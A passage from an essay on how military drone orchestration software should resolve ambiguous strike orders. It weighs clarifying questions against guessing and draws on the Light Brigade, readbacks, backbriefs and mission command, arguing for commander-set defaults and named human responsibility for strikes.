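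Buyers can add to that pressure. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports from documents obtained through a lawsuit that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The request was about refusals, not clarifying questions, and nothing ties it to the Orchestrator. But a test that counts every response other than action as a failure will penalise questions too.

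The workload problem is smaller if the software doesn't treat all orders alike. Most of the 120 orders would be about routes, formations and batteries, where an operator can usually correct a mistake. If only five are strikes, the software could ask the operator to confirm the target of each one, adding five questions an hour, and guess more freely about the rest. This would use the operator's attention where a mistake can't be undone, and the engineers wouldn't need an accurate probability to decide when to ask.

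Asking a question can't help when the link is down or the operator doesn't know the answer. Somebody has to choose a default for those cases in advance, and a commander can do that better than an engineer who has never seen the mission.

### Soldiers interpret orders too

One objection to all three positions is that soldiers constantly receive unclear orders and often act on them without asking, so it may be unfair to expect more of a machine.

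Freestone cites the charge of the Light Brigade in 1854 as a classic case of a vague order. Lord Raglan, watching from high ground, ordered the British cavalry to stop the enemy from taking away "the guns". He could see captured guns on a nearby ridge, but the cavalry commander, Lord Lucan, was down in the valley and couldn't. Lucan asked the messenger which guns Raglan meant, and by most accounts the messenger gestured angrily towards the far end of the valley, where the Russian artillery was. The Light Brigade charged it, and more than a hundred men died.

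Lucan did ask, but his question failed because the person who answered it hadn't given the order, and because Raglan and Lucan were looking at different scenes. A drone's question about two trucks can fail for the same reasons.

Armies have since developed better ways to catch misunderstandings. A readback, in which the receiver repeats the order, catches mishearings, such as 500 metres for 1,500, and would be useful for a voice-controlled drone on a noisy battlefield. In a backbrief, the receiver explains the order in their own words and describes how they intend to carry it out, which can reveal a misunderstanding. Fury's plan approval is a kind of backbrief.

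A soldier's backbrief can also cover what might go wrong, and this is probably the most useful part for a drone to copy. Before take-off, the orchestrator could tell the commander, "If I find more than one truck, I will hold and send you a picture." The commander could accept that or replace it with another instruction, such as attacking the truck nearest the gate. The commander would then have settled the ambiguity before the drone found any trucks, and the decision would still apply if the link failed.

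The strongest version of the objection appeals to mission command, a principle many Western armies teach. A commander explains the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. A sergeant ordered to keep the ammunition at the airfield might block the road instead of attacking the truck, and the commander would be pleased. On this view, a good subordinate interprets an order without asking.

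But mission command gives subordinates freedom over the means if they know the purpose. If the commander wants to block a narrow gate with a wreck, either truck will do, and a drone that knows this can pick one without asking. If the commander wants to destroy ammunition that only one truck is carrying, hitting the other leaves the ammunition intact. A drone told only to "destroy the truck" doesn't know which case it is in. Telling it the purpose would often be more useful than giving it a longer description of the truck.

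Orders leave out much of what soldiers know about a commander's purpose. According to a study of command intent that Freestone quotes, people with the same education and history can leave many things unsaid, such as the wish to avoid casualties. Training on military documents should give a model some of this background, but it won't include the conversation at breakfast in which the commander explained why the covered truck mattered.

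Freestone also trusts soldiers because they face consequences. They can lose their unit's respect or be court-martialed, and they feel guilt. None of this applies to a drone, so Freestone concludes that it can't have a soldier's place in the chain of command. This is a good reason to keep a named person responsible for each strike. It is weaker evidence that a soldier will interpret an order more accurately than a drone, since Lucan had every incentive to get his order right and still misread it.

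Ten drones running the same model are also likely to misread an unclear order in the same way at the same time. If ten sergeants received that order, some would probably misread it and others wouldn't, and one might call back to check. A fleet of drones could therefore be more accurate than soldiers on average and still do far more damage when it misreads an order, and the operator wouldn't be warned by seeing two subordinates do different things.

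For these reasons Freestone argues that machines should be held to a lower risk of miscommunication than people are. That seems right for large fleets, where one misreading can be repeated many times. It is less obvious for a single drone under close supervision. If the drone misread fewer orders than a trained crew would, keeping the crew would mean accepting more strikes on the wrong truck. Freestone argues from linguistics and history and doesn't measure how often machines or people misread orders. A fair test would give orchestrators and trained soldiers the same unclear orders. The Pentagon could provide half of the comparison by publishing how the contest's entrants handled orders that fitted more than one target.
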